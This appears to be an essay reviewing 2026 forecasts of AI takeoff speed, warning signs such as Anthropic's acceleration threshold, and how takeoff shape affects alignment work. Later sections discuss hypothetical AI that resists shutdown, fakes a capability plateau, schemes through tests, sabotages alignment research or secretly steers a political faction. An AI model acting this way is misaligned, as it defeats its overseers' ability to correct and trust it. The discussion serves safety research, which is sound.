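The trading firm Jane Street hosted a debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson in 2011. According to a sponsor's notice in Patel (2026), *Noam Brown*, the firm arranged a new panel on the same question for October 2026 in San Francisco, with Kokotajlo, Ege Erdil, Ryan Greenblatt and Jaime Sevilla. Kokotajlo and Erdil also discussed the question on Patel's podcast in November.

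Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a 10–20% chance of a software intelligence explosion within three years, meaning roughly ten years of progress in six months. He thought the evidence for such a feedback loop was too weak to justify a higher probability. Kokotajlo thought full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027. He expects progress to accelerate after that, and current weaknesses, such as AI's need for far more data than people need, to disappear fairly quickly. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, summarises the disagreement by comparing their probabilities that an explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, which are about 20% for Erdil and more than 50% for Kokotajlo.

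Erdil would move from 20% (odds of one to four) to 50% (even odds) if he saw evidence four times as likely under Kokotajlo's view as under his own. If he started from 10%, the evidence would have to be nine times as likely. Both agreed that the difference between them was not huge, and that the world is badly unprepared even if Erdil's figure is right. They differ much more on less dramatic paths, since Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

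For 2027, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. Kokotajlo could easily accept both predictions, so they won't settle much between the two. Kokotajlo's expectation of superintelligence in 2027 is a better test, but its failure would be weaker evidence than its success. Suppose one forecaster gives a 55% chance that the SAR will arrive by the end of 2027 and another gives 5%. If it arrives, the odds shift towards the first forecaster by a factor of 11, and if it doesn't, they shift towards the second by only 2.1. The forecast also assumes that companies won't deliberately slow down, so if they do, the outcome can't count for or against it.

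Tadepalli (2026) makes a more specific objection to the November update in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. METR's evidence is about automating AI research, but TED-AI would also have to excel at everything else. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time often think this last step needs data from outside AI research, which faster research can't supply by itself. Tadepalli argues that METR's findings shouldn't change their minds about that step. This seems right, so the forecast for TED-AI deserves less confidence than the one for the SAR. Faster research could still help indirectly by producing AI that learns from less data, as Kokotajlo expects.

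Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's conclusions but grew uncomfortable with them on reflection, partly because Anthropic may have had much more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute. If experiment compute grew faster than before, AI's labour accounts for less of the speed-up, and Cotra's estimate of a tenfold labour uplift is probably too high.

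Other forecasters fall between Erdil and Kokotajlo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of the SAR in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He worries that some people now expect superintelligence in 2027, but he also thinks they should have revised their forecasts months before they did, given what the companies were already saying.

### Dates and takeoff speeds

The gap between a forecaster's dates for two AI milestones can differ from how long the forecaster expects takeoff to last. In mid-2026 Greenblatt told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expected full automation of AI research in about 2030 or 2031. His median date for AI that beats all humans on the job was about 2033, more than two years later. Yet he thought that once AI research was fully automated, AI would probably reach that level within a year.

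These answers are consistent. Imagine three equally likely futures.

| Future | AI research automated | AI beats all humans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2028 | 2029 | 1 year |
| B | 2030 | 2040 | 10 years |
| C | 2033 | 2034 | 1 year |
| Median | 2030 | 2034 | 1 year |

The median dates are four years apart, but the median gap is only one year. Subtracting one published median from another can therefore make a forecaster seem to expect a much slower takeoff than they do.

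In February, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the length of takeoff, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, was about one year, and Lifland's was about two. Cotra also thinks going from automated AI research to uncontrollably powerful AI could take a year or less, according to Wiblin's summary of an interview. These forecasters disagree more about when takeoff will begin than about how long it will last.

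Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who aren't especially worried about extinction now expect human-level AI within a few years but a very slow takeoff. A survey covering only when human-level AI will arrive would miss disagreement about takeoff speed.

Two recent reviews have the same limitation, because they score predictions about AI progress in general. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' predictions with 18 months of results. The public and superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most. AI researchers underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Events the leaders expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

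Forecasters erred in both directions in 2025. Respondents to the AI 2025 forecasting survey expected the top score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached only 81%. They also underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, even accurate benchmark forecasts may not reveal someone's timelines, because two people can expect the same scores but disagree about how much progress towards human-level AI those scores represent. This is an important difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize.

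These results are a reason to distrust forecasts that assume AI progress will soon slow down. They are weak evidence for an intelligence explosion, because people can also underestimate steady exponential growth. A more useful survey would ask respondents to suppose that AI has just fully automated AI research and to estimate how many months will pass before it outperforms experts in every field. Repeating the survey every year would show whether forecasters were changing their minds about how fast takeoff will be or only about when it will start.

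### How much agreement is worth

Many of the people who changed their forecasts in November were reacting to the same report and to one another, so their number makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel thought it was probably most of a decade away. The essay uses METR's findings as evidence, and Patel wrote parts of it with help from Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, gives Patel's interview with Christiano as a further reason to shorten his own timelines.

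The same thing happens with the models' inputs. When Kokotajlo estimated in August how much AI was speeding up programmers, he used Anthropic's staff survey and a private estimate by Greenblatt. He partly deferred to Greenblatt and Lifland on how quickly that speed-up was growing. If the three then give similar dates, that is partly because they share inputs.

Whether forecasters' evidence is independent can make a large difference to the odds. Suppose five forecasters each find evidence that is three times as likely if an explosion is coming soon as if it isn't. If their findings are independent, together they multiply the odds by 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243, but if all five are reading the same report, the odds should only triple. All five would also be wrong in the same way if METR overestimated AI's share of the speed-up.

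The forecasts have some value even though they share sources. Experienced forecasters may notice problems that no model includes, and some have private information. Christiano, for instance, recently joined OpenAI's board. He gave the interview as a private citizen, and outsiders can't tell whether anything he learned on the board affected his estimate. His revised dates may add something to the public evidence, but nobody can say how much.

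The disagreements are easier to interpret. Erdil, Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project all had access to METR's report but reached very different conclusions about 2027. They disagree mainly about whether AI research will keep accelerating and whether the speedup will spread to skills outside AI research. We can't answer either question from one company's faster progress. A forecast based mainly on evidence from elsewhere, such as Google DeepMind's steady capability index, would add more than another forecast based on Anthropic's data.

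## Would the turning point be visible in advance?

Experienced forecasters read METR's report and still disagreed about whether AI research will keep accelerating, so a change in some measure is not enough to give a useful warning of takeoff. People have to see that progress has sped up, know whether it will keep speeding up, and persuade others to act while that can still help. A company might notice a speed-up in its own records without knowing whether it will last.

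### What GDP would miss

Gradualists expect economic growth to be the warning. If Christiano is right that weaker AI will transform industry before stronger AI arrives, world output will grow at an unprecedented pace while there is still time to respond.

But AI can grow very fast for years before it has much effect on total output. Suppose AI accounts for 0.1% of world output, its output rises tenfold every year, and the rest of the economy stands still. AI adds 0.9% to total output in the first year, which could look like ordinary good growth. It adds 9% in the second year and 82% in the third. By Christiano's test this is a fast takeoff, even though AI's own growth rate never changes, because total output hardly grows before it first doubles within a year.

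If AI's output tripled every year instead, its yearly contribution to growth would take about four years to climb from 2% to 84%, and the takeoff would be on the border between slow and fast. Christiano later raised his probability of a fast takeoff by this test from 30% to 40–50%, with almost all of it in cases close to that border. He still has a reason to expect earlier effects, which is that AI that can do only short tasks makes the people who work with it more productive, so together they produce more than the sum of what each could alone. The stronger this effect is, the sooner AI measurably raises output.

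Growth statistics can also hide AI's progress because they weight each sector by its share of spending. If a sector with 5% of spending doubles its output in a year, it adds about five percentage points to growth. If its prices then fall so far that it takes only 1% of spending, the next doubling adds one point. This is the Baumol effect, which gives slow sectors such as construction and health care a growing weight in the total. Firms also take years to reorganise around a new technology, and output can dip in the meantime. And when an AI company uses an unreleased model to build the next one, that use involves no sale, so the activity that matters most for takeoff barely appears in the national accounts.

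Rapid growth in output would therefore be strong evidence of a takeoff, but ordinary growth does little to rule one out. AI companies' revenue and share prices should respond sooner, although they too depend on what the companies choose to sell.

### When the point of no return might come

Kokotajlo has a more basic objection to using GDP as a warning sign. People who want to prevent a catastrophe need warning before the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change how a takeoff turns out. Economic growth and the point of no return both result from AI's capabilities, but they may require different capabilities and follow them after different delays. Anyone who relies on GDP has to explain why growth would come before the point of no return.

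To speed up the whole economy, AI must be cheaper than people in many jobs. Firms must also design products, build factories and displace established competitors. A single AI that cost $1 million a day to run would be useless for that, but it might be able to direct a political faction secretly. An AI with bad goals might need to do even less. If its developers had used a faulty safety method, it could support the senior people who already believed the method worked. Kokotajlo also imagines rival powers hoarding their best AI as in a cold war, and persuasive AI damaging public debate so badly that people can no longer solve the problem.

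These scenarios show that the point of no return could come before economic growth speeds up, but not how likely that is. Kokotajlo himself says it could come years afterwards. Christiano was not persuaded that it will come first. He thinks companies will develop AI products much faster than earlier technologies, so each generation could affect the economy before a much better one replaces it.

They also disagreed about a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but the growth of world output accelerated strongly only around 1850. Kokotajlo concludes that much of the world had passed a point of no return before any economist could have seen an acceleration in the global figures. Christiano replied that growth was already extraordinary by 1700. The population of the United Kingdom grew by about 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500 and by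 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700. Even 0.14% was very fast by earlier standards, since a population growing at that rate for 6,000 years would multiply more than 4,000-fold. Kokotajlo accepted that this weakened his example. It also suggests watching the leading country's figures rather than the world's, because they changed much earlier. For AI, the closest equivalent is data from the leading companies.

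The point of no return may not be visible. Mowshowitz distinguishes it from the date when AI takes over AI research and from the date when AIs are plainly in charge. He expects people to gradually lose the ability to change course, and considers it unlikely but realistic that this will happen during 2027. If people lose control before anyone can tell, a visible takeover will come too late to serve as a warning. Kokotajlo therefore proposes judging takeoffs by what happens before the point of no return, such as whether there are warning shots and how widely people recognise the danger.

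### How long two curves look alike

Measures of AI progress should react sooner than GDP, but an accelerating process can resemble a steady one for a long time. Imagine two processes that start at 1 and at first grow at a continuous rate of 70% a year, enough to double in about a year. One follows the growth equation with *p* = 1 and remains exponential. The other has *p* = 1.5. After *t* years they have reached

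*e*<sup>0.7*t*</sup> and 1/(1 − 0.35*t*)<sup>2</sup>

| Time | Exponential | *p* = 1.5 | Gap | Time left before the asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.42 | 1.47 | 4% | 28 months |
| 1 year | 2.01 | 2.37 | 18% | 22 months |
| 18 months | 2.86 | 4.43 | 55% | 16 months |
| 2 years | 4.06 | 11.1 | 2.7-fold | 10 months |
| 2.5 years | 5.75 | 64 | 11-fold | 4 months |

The second curve reaches its asymptote at about 2.9 years. Measured in progress at the original pace, it is only 18 days ahead after six months and less than three months ahead after a year.

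Gaps this small would be hard to detect with real measures. METR's figures imply that Anthropic's capability index used to rise by about 15 points a year. If the index tracks the logarithm of *A*, the two curves would be less than one point apart after six months and about 3.5 points apart after a year. The one-year gap is close to the margin of error on a single leading model's score.

Analysts can reduce this error by comparing trends across many models, but the trends are uncertain too. Suppose an analyst measured the accelerating curve with the same proportional error as METR's estimate for Anthropic. In the first year, the curve's average growth rate is 1.23 times the starting rate. The 95% interval would run from about 1.0 to 1.8, so the analyst couldn't rule out that growth hadn't sped up at all. In the second year, the average is 2.2 times the starting rate. Even the least favourable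 of METR's methods would then show a speed-up, but only ten months would remain before the asymptote, or six if scores trailed the research behind them by four months.

At that point the analyst would know that growth had sped up but not whether it would keep accelerating. Someone who assumed that growth would continue at the second year's average rate would expect *A* to roughly double in the next six months, but on the accelerating curve it rises almost sixfold.

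Small errors in *p* also matter. If *p* were 1.4, the curve would be only 4% lower after one year, but its asymptote would come almost nine months later. This is one reason forecasters can give very different dates from the same data.

The example is more pessimistic than reality in one respect, because it leaves out delays between rounds of improvement, which would stretch out the end of the curve. Slower initial growth would also give people longer to collect data, since halving the starting rate doubles every time in the table. But the acceleration would still become obvious only after most of the available time had passed.

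People inside AI companies are the most likely to notice a takeoff early, because they can see how much research AI is doing and test models before release.

### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic has tried to define in advance what would count as a turning point. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for automated research. The company considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. It also considers it met if there is a "dramatic acceleration", which requires all of the following:

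- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. The pace must also be double the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
- Automation of research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or generally higher productivity.
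- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. If larger training runs and better algorithms each normally triple effective compute in a year, together they multiply it by 9, and a doubled pace would multiply it by 81. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily double the pace.

An earlier version of the policy used a fixed baseline, the average pace of progress between early 2018 and early 2024. Under the current version, which is more demanding, if a new training method had raised progress to 1.3 times the older pace for three model generations without much help from AI, the threshold would rise to 2.6 times the older pace. So it matters a good deal whether reasoning training or AI assistance caused the speed-up of late 2025.

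Anthropic's position changed quickly in the autumn. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) traced the change through successive versions of the prospectus for the company's stock market listing.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic warns investors that it may not identify an acceleration until after it has occurred |
| 2 November | Anthropic adds that this has already happened in the past, and says it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
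| 5 November | METR publishes its finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled |
| 6 November | Cotra argues that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold |
| 9 November | Anthropic says its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met the threshold, but calls this uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic says it has met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models |

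Zinner points out that the last two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

Cotra reached her conclusion by comparing METR's public report with the wording of the policy, which requires only that automation be a plausible cause of the doubling. Her reading is reasonable, but METR's data can't establish it. The central estimate of 1.9 is just below the threshold, and its interval extends well to either side. METR also compared recent progress with the average over an earlier period, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace.

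The word "expect" in the policy lets Anthropic act on forecasts, which could give earlier warning than benchmark trends but are harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. By the time a benchmark trend changes, the research that changed it is over, so a company that waits for the trend will always decide late. But Anthropic had METR redact its forecasts of future models, and it hasn't said which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, so outsiders can read the determination but can't check it.

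Secrecy had already limited what the public could learn from the August risk report. The public version put the speed-up at less than twofold, so readers could not tell whether Anthropic was far from its threshold or almost at it. The private central estimate was just below two, and Brinsa reports METR's view that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Those who saw the private evidence didn't disagree sharply about it. METR thought the July models might have crossed the threshold, but Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. It had been more critical earlier in the year, when its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company hadn't adequately supported the February edition's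 claim that the risk was very low.

People's views of the threshold therefore depend partly on what they can see. Anthropic's staff have the full record, METR saw much of it, and Cotra used only METR's public report. Investors and everyone else learned of the determination from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for the sale of 825 million shares. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom. The news may have appeared in the filing first because companies that sell shares can be sued for concealing important risks.

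Anthropic had better data than anyone else and a definition written in advance, but its determination that progress had accelerated came about a year after the date from which METR measures the faster pace. Recognising it late was still useful, because the speed-up was only about twofold and AI had not yet taken over the research. If progress were accelerating faster, a year's delay could use up most of the time a company had left to respond.

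Knowing that the acceleration will continue is harder still, and the policy's third condition requires this forecast. METR found no obvious bottleneck, which is useful evidence, but some bottlenecks become visible only after others disappear. For example, while researchers spend most of their time writing code, nobody can be sure how much a shortage of experiments would slow them down. The shortage may start to matter once AI writes the code. Randomised experiments like those Ho and Whitfill propose could reveal such a limit early, so they would be better evidence than a further extension of the trend.

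### Smoke under the door

Even good evidence might not make people act. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) illustrates this with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. In five of eight groups of three students, nobody responded, even when the smoke made them cough. Each student tried to look calm while checking the others' reactions, so they saw only people who looked calm.

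Yudkowsky argues that AI will produce plenty of warning signs but nothing that works like a fire alarm, because someone will always be able to explain each sign away. Smoke coming under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false. But people leave more readily when they hear an alarm, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody has to worry about looking foolish.

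He argues in part that if people misjudge how hard various tasks are for a computer, the first impressive ones that AI manages will tend to be those whose difficulty they most overestimated. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned something about progress in AI, but also that chess requires less general intelligence than many had thought. A sceptic can respond to every milestone by saying that it, too, required less general intelligence than expected.

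Yudkowsky also doubts that experts will recognise when general AI is near. He reports that leading researchers said they would believe it was near once they could see how to build it with current tools, once their work no longer felt difficult, and once their systems' intelligence seemed magical to them. He thinks none of this will happen much before general AI itself. Researchers at the frontier always find the work difficult, because nobody pays experts to do what has become easy. In 1901, two years before he helped achieve powered flight, Wilbur Wright said it was fifty years away. In 1939, three years before he oversaw a chain reaction in uranium, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that one was impossible. People outside the leading project usually know even less about how close it is to success.

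Such anecdotes can't show how often experts miss a breakthrough, since someone could also collect predictions of fifty years that were about right. Yudkowsky argues that the accurate and mistaken predictions feel the same to the people making them. A reader of the essay compared this to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is always 20 more rolls, even just before the last one. Past rolls don't help predict the next one, but AI research leaves a record of capabilities, costs and speeds, and trends in that record can give some warning when the remaining steps resemble earlier ones. If general AI depends on an unknown insight, as Yudkowsky thought likely, the die comparison fits better.

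The essay's social prediction has held up less well. Yudkowsky expected that even when the signs became blatant, respectable people would say only that general AI might be ten or fifteen years away. Christiano now gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, and Brinsa reports that in September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. People can evidently say that the danger is close without losing their standing. Yudkowsky did allow that this might happen very late, so these statements are consistent with his view if the end really is near. He was also right to expect continued disagreement, since Erdil's median date for full automation is still 2040.

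METR's report worked somewhat like a fire alarm. Many forecasters changed their forecasts only after it appeared, although the companies had already described a similar pace. One reason is that METR was independent, so its report was better evidence. But common knowledge could also explain why so many forecasts changed within the same few weeks. Each forecaster knew that the others had read the report, so it became safer to name an early date.

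People can change their forecasts without acting on them. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that people leave when a fire alarm rings partly because they practised doing so at school. The AI equivalent would be to pick a sign in advance, even a somewhat arbitrary one, and rehearse what to do when it appears. Anthropic's threshold comes close, because the policy sets out plans for tighter security, closer monitoring of AI development and systematic alignment tests. The policy also recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. When the company announced that it had met the threshold, it said it was still "evaluating the implications". When it updated its policy page on 2 December, the page still listed the July version as current.

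## How the expected shape of takeoff changes safety research

Anthropic's plans for an acceleration include alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. Researchers can run these tests only on models that already exist, so they have to judge whether the results will hold for much stronger ones. If capability climbs steadily, they can find failures in one generation of models and fix them before the next, but after a sudden jump their methods must work the first time on a system unlike any before it.

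### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, predicts a break of the first kind in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects that some AI will eventually generalise well enough to master fields such as physics, biotechnology and psychology, probably without specific training for its most impressive feats. He calls this the "sharp left turn", and thinks the AI's good behaviour will break down at the same point. The turn needn't involve recursive self-improvement, since humans became far more capable than other animals without redesigning their own brains.

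Soares illustrates this with an invented company called OpenMind. Its staff train AIs in video games to pursue objectives described in English, to let certain characters remove them from the game, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft. The AIs also learn to answer moral questions well, and the staff conclude that alignment is easy. Then one system starts to generalise far beyond its training. It still avoids wishful thinking, because accurate beliefs help with almost any goal, but it is no longer willing to be shut down, because shutdown would get in the way of almost any goal.

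An AI can learn the same lessons about thinking accurately from many different tasks, but Soares sees nothing comparable that would lead it to the particular goals its developers want. He compares this to evolution. Our ancestors were selected for leaving descendants, and this gave them hunger and sexual desire. When people became clever enough to understand what evolution had selected for, they invented condoms rather than adopting it as their goal.

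One reader of Soares's essay asked why an AI wouldn't become superhuman at science well before it pursued goals coherently enough to resist shutdown. Even if the two abilities share an underlying structure, an AI might gain them at very different times. Matter and energy are equivalent, but learning to harness huge amounts of energy didn't let people create huge amounts of matter. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capabilities, and attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise the AI.

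If Soares is right, good test results from today's models are weak evidence that more powerful ones will be safe, and the most valuable research is early, foundational work on how to aim a powerful AI at any chosen goal, which he thinks almost nobody is doing. He admits that his view is hard to test, because he expects little further evidence before it is too late. He could imagine changing his mind if AI passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, but he didn't say which ones. AI's recent successes in mathematics therefore don't clearly count against his view, though each new ability that arrives without a sharp left turn should make his prediction somewhat less likely.

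### Which research will happen anyway

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022) that the shape of takeoff changes the whole job of a safety researcher. In a sudden takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it does now, so people who already worry about catastrophe will have to do most of the alignment research. They can choose a technical problem and try to solve it, as scientists in any other field do.

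In a gradual takeoff, weaker AI systems have alignment problems too, and companies employ many people to fix them. Longtermists should then look for the problems that these people will neglect. Finding them takes sociological as well as technical judgement, because a project's value depends on what will be obvious to other people, and when.

Shlegeris gives the example of debate, in which AIs argue against each other to help a person judge an answer. Another is iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), in which people use AI assistants to supervise the training of better ones. He once thought that only alignment specialists would think of using these methods. He came to believe that companies would routinely use simple versions of them, since anyone training a new model would naturally get help from the old one. His slightly exaggerated slogan was "IDA is futurism, not a proposal". The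 specialists' contribution was to work out how far such methods could go.

### What a steep slope offers that a cliff doesn't

In *Continuity Assumptions* (2022), Jan Kulveit argues that many disagreements about AI safety come down to whether people expect AI capabilities to rise very fast but continuously or to jump suddenly. The two look the same from a distance, but a continuous rise would produce intermediate systems, such as an AI that is fairly general but bad at planning, or one that tries to deceive people but does it badly.

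Suppose developers keep testing a model for deception while they train it. On a continuous path, there will be a period in which it deceives people clumsily before it can do so undetected. The developers can stop training at that point, try remedies, and show the evidence to people who doubted the danger. Kulveit doesn't think this solves alignment, because people could still end up powerless in a world they no longer understood even if every individual system behaved well.

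A commenter on *Continuity Assumptions* imagined a new algorithm that takes an AI from the level of a preschool child to superintelligence in 24 hours. This path is continuous but gives researchers hardly any time to learn from the systems along it. Kulveit replied that the developers could still stop the training run as it passed human level. Another commenter objected that a misaligned AI might fake a plateau at that level until it was much stronger. The first commenter expected the climb to take a year or two rather than 24 hours, but thought even that would make little difference, because the problems would be hard and competition would rule out a pause.

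A continuous takeoff gives developers a chance to stop, but this helps little if they test too rarely, if the AI can fool the tests, or if they carry on whatever the tests show.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky thinks a gradual takeoff doesn't solve the central problem. He compares it to raising a dragon in a city. However slowly the dragon grows, people can practise only while it is too weak to burn the city down, and one day they will have to rely on those lessons when it is strong enough to do so. Similarly, *Contra Collier on IABIED* argues that the core case for danger doesn't depend on a rapid intelligence explosion.

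*What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* collects several replies to this position. Christiano agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but thinks they can learn from experiments and failures before it. Shlegeris asks which crucial problems researchers couldn't find in weaker models even if they looked hard.

How takeoff affects safety research depends on when AIs start trying to undermine their developers and when they become able to succeed. Shlegeris argues that if AIs start trying long before they could succeed, researchers can catch failed attempts and test remedies. If AIs become extremely capable long before they start trying, researchers can use them to help with alignment. The worst case is that AIs start trying at about the same time as they become able to succeed.

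Takeoff speed still matters for research, even though a final untested step remains at any speed. Thresholds that are two years apart at today's pace would be about ten weeks apart if progress ran ten times as fast. Richard Ngo's view that settling the old debate would change safety work little is therefore right about smoothness but not about speed. A smooth two-month takeoff would present researchers with much the same difficulty as a sudden one, while a smooth ten-year takeoff would be quite different.

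### Is it safer to start early?

Time with powerful AI may be useful enough to justify starting takeoff sooner so that it lasts longer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that many people at the company considered short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest combination. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the reasoning, although its authors don't fully accept it.

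A slow takeoff after a long wait would be safer still, but waiting might make a slow takeoff less likely. More companies would join the race, making it harder for them to agree to slow down. Unused computing power could also pile up (a "compute overhang"), so whoever found the right method could scale it up at once.

One commenter guessed that delaying AI by six months now would shorten takeoff by about three months. If so, the delay is worthwhile only if a month during takeoff is worth less than two months beforehand. Another commenter thought a month during takeoff was worth about ten months beforehand, because researchers learn much more from experiments on powerful systems.

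Time during takeoff is plausibly worth more, but there is less reason to think that an early start makes takeoff slow. Companies have limited control over how fast the technology can improve. Using up spare chips early wouldn't prevent a software intelligence explosion, because it needs no additional hardware. The chips already installed could run a larger workforce of AI researchers.

Agreement among a few companies may not be enough either. Patel reports Christiano's warning that China could steal a superintelligence from a poorly secured company in the middle of an intelligence explosion. Slowing down could then be too risky for the company, even if it saw its own models going wrong.

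### A year's learning in a few weeks

Many people now worry about a takeoff that is continuous but extremely fast. At ten times today's pace, a year of progress would take about five weeks. Intermediate systems would still exist, but each would soon be out of date.

Suppose a safety project takes 12 weeks, and that people spend three of them deciding what to test and whether to believe the results. If a new generation of models arrives every 26 weeks, researchers can finish two projects per generation. If models arrive ten times as often, each generation lasts only 2.6 weeks. Even if AI does the other nine weeks of work instantly, the next models arrive before people have finished their three weeks of work. Unless the company waits, it must either go ahead without the results or let AI make those judgements too.

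In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith concludes that AI must do much of the safety work. He thinks that using fast AI labour to improve capabilities while relying on slow, scarce human labour for safety would likely lead to disaster. His goal is an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and it could help with the remaining safety work.

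Carlsmith sorts research by how easily people can check it. Some work has a score that either improves or doesn't. Ordinary science is harder to judge, but experiments and mathematics are well-tested ways to check it. Conceptual research, such as deciding whether an argument for a system's safety makes sense, has to be checked mostly by thinking, and people have a poor record of reaching agreement in such fields. He would automate the testable research first and use it to develop better ways of checking the rest. The plan could still fail if the AIs secretly sabotaged their research or held back their best work, or if companies gave the project too little time and computing power.

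Christiano's hopes are similar. According to Patel, he thinks better grading will help with the next few generations of models, but no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He hopes AIs will find a solution during the intelligence explosion. Combining approaches might improve the odds, since three independent approaches with a 40% chance each would give a 78% chance that at least one works. But if they share a weakness, they may all fail together, and researchers would still have to know which one to trust.

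### What AI researchers have achieved so far

*Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) tested nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 on a stand-in for a central problem: how people can supervise AI smarter than themselves. A weak model had to teach a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best possible performance, and the score was the share closed. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in seven days. After five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, the AIs had closed 97%.

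Their best method also closed 94% of the gap on mathematics, but only 47% on coding. When Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement. The company had deliberately chosen a problem with one objective score, which most alignment problems lack.

In a larger study that followed in August, Anthropic had Claude train models itself to find ways to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. Its methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score on existing benchmarks. The best ones also worked on tests Claude hadn't seen, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

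In the part most relevant to takeoff, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, the weaker model closed 65% of the gap, almost as much as the 72% that Anthropic's own procedure closed in the released version. Anthropic did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks, and acknowledges that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark.

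Anthropic ran this test because it might one day want Claude to align its own stronger successors, much as Shlegeris predicted. In the 12-week project, the results show that AI can shorten the nine weeks of work but not the three weeks of judgement. Anthropic concluded from the April experiment that designing good evaluations was replacing proposing and testing ideas as the main bottleneck. By Shlegeris's reasoning, longtermist researchers should concentrate on the problems that companies can't yet measure.

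### Trusting the work before anyone can check it

Relying on AI for alignment research could fail even if the AI isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden aim). *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, considers a plan in which each generation of AI helps to assess the next. Whoever assesses the new model has to estimate the probability that it is scheming, which requires judgements that have no clear standard and on which people make systematic mistakes.

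If developers train an AI on human approval, it learns to produce research that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be those that reviewers miss. AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. Later experiments expose errors of judgement in most sciences, but in alignment, researchers might discover the mistake only after a company has deployed a dangerous model.

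Bowkis and colleagues also warn about adding up evidence that shares a hidden assumption. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming, and it passes ten tests. An honest model always passes, while a schemer has a 50% chance of passing each one. If the tests are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.02%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten rely on a false assumption and any schemer would pass them. The probability of scheming is then about 2.5%, a hundred times higher, and even a thousand more tests of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

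Researchers could train AI on easier judgements and hope the skill carries over to harder ones, but they can't confirm that it has unless they can check the harder judgements. They could also break a hard judgement into parts that people can check. However, Bowkis and colleagues point out that some parts will still need difficult judgement, and that existing methods for recombining the parts don't handle correlated evidence well.

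Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that companies face similar problems when they automate other research. This gives companies a reason to solve these problems, which may also slow the growth of capabilities. The reassurance is limited because more of the results in capabilities research can be measured with a simple score, so AI may speed it up before safety research.

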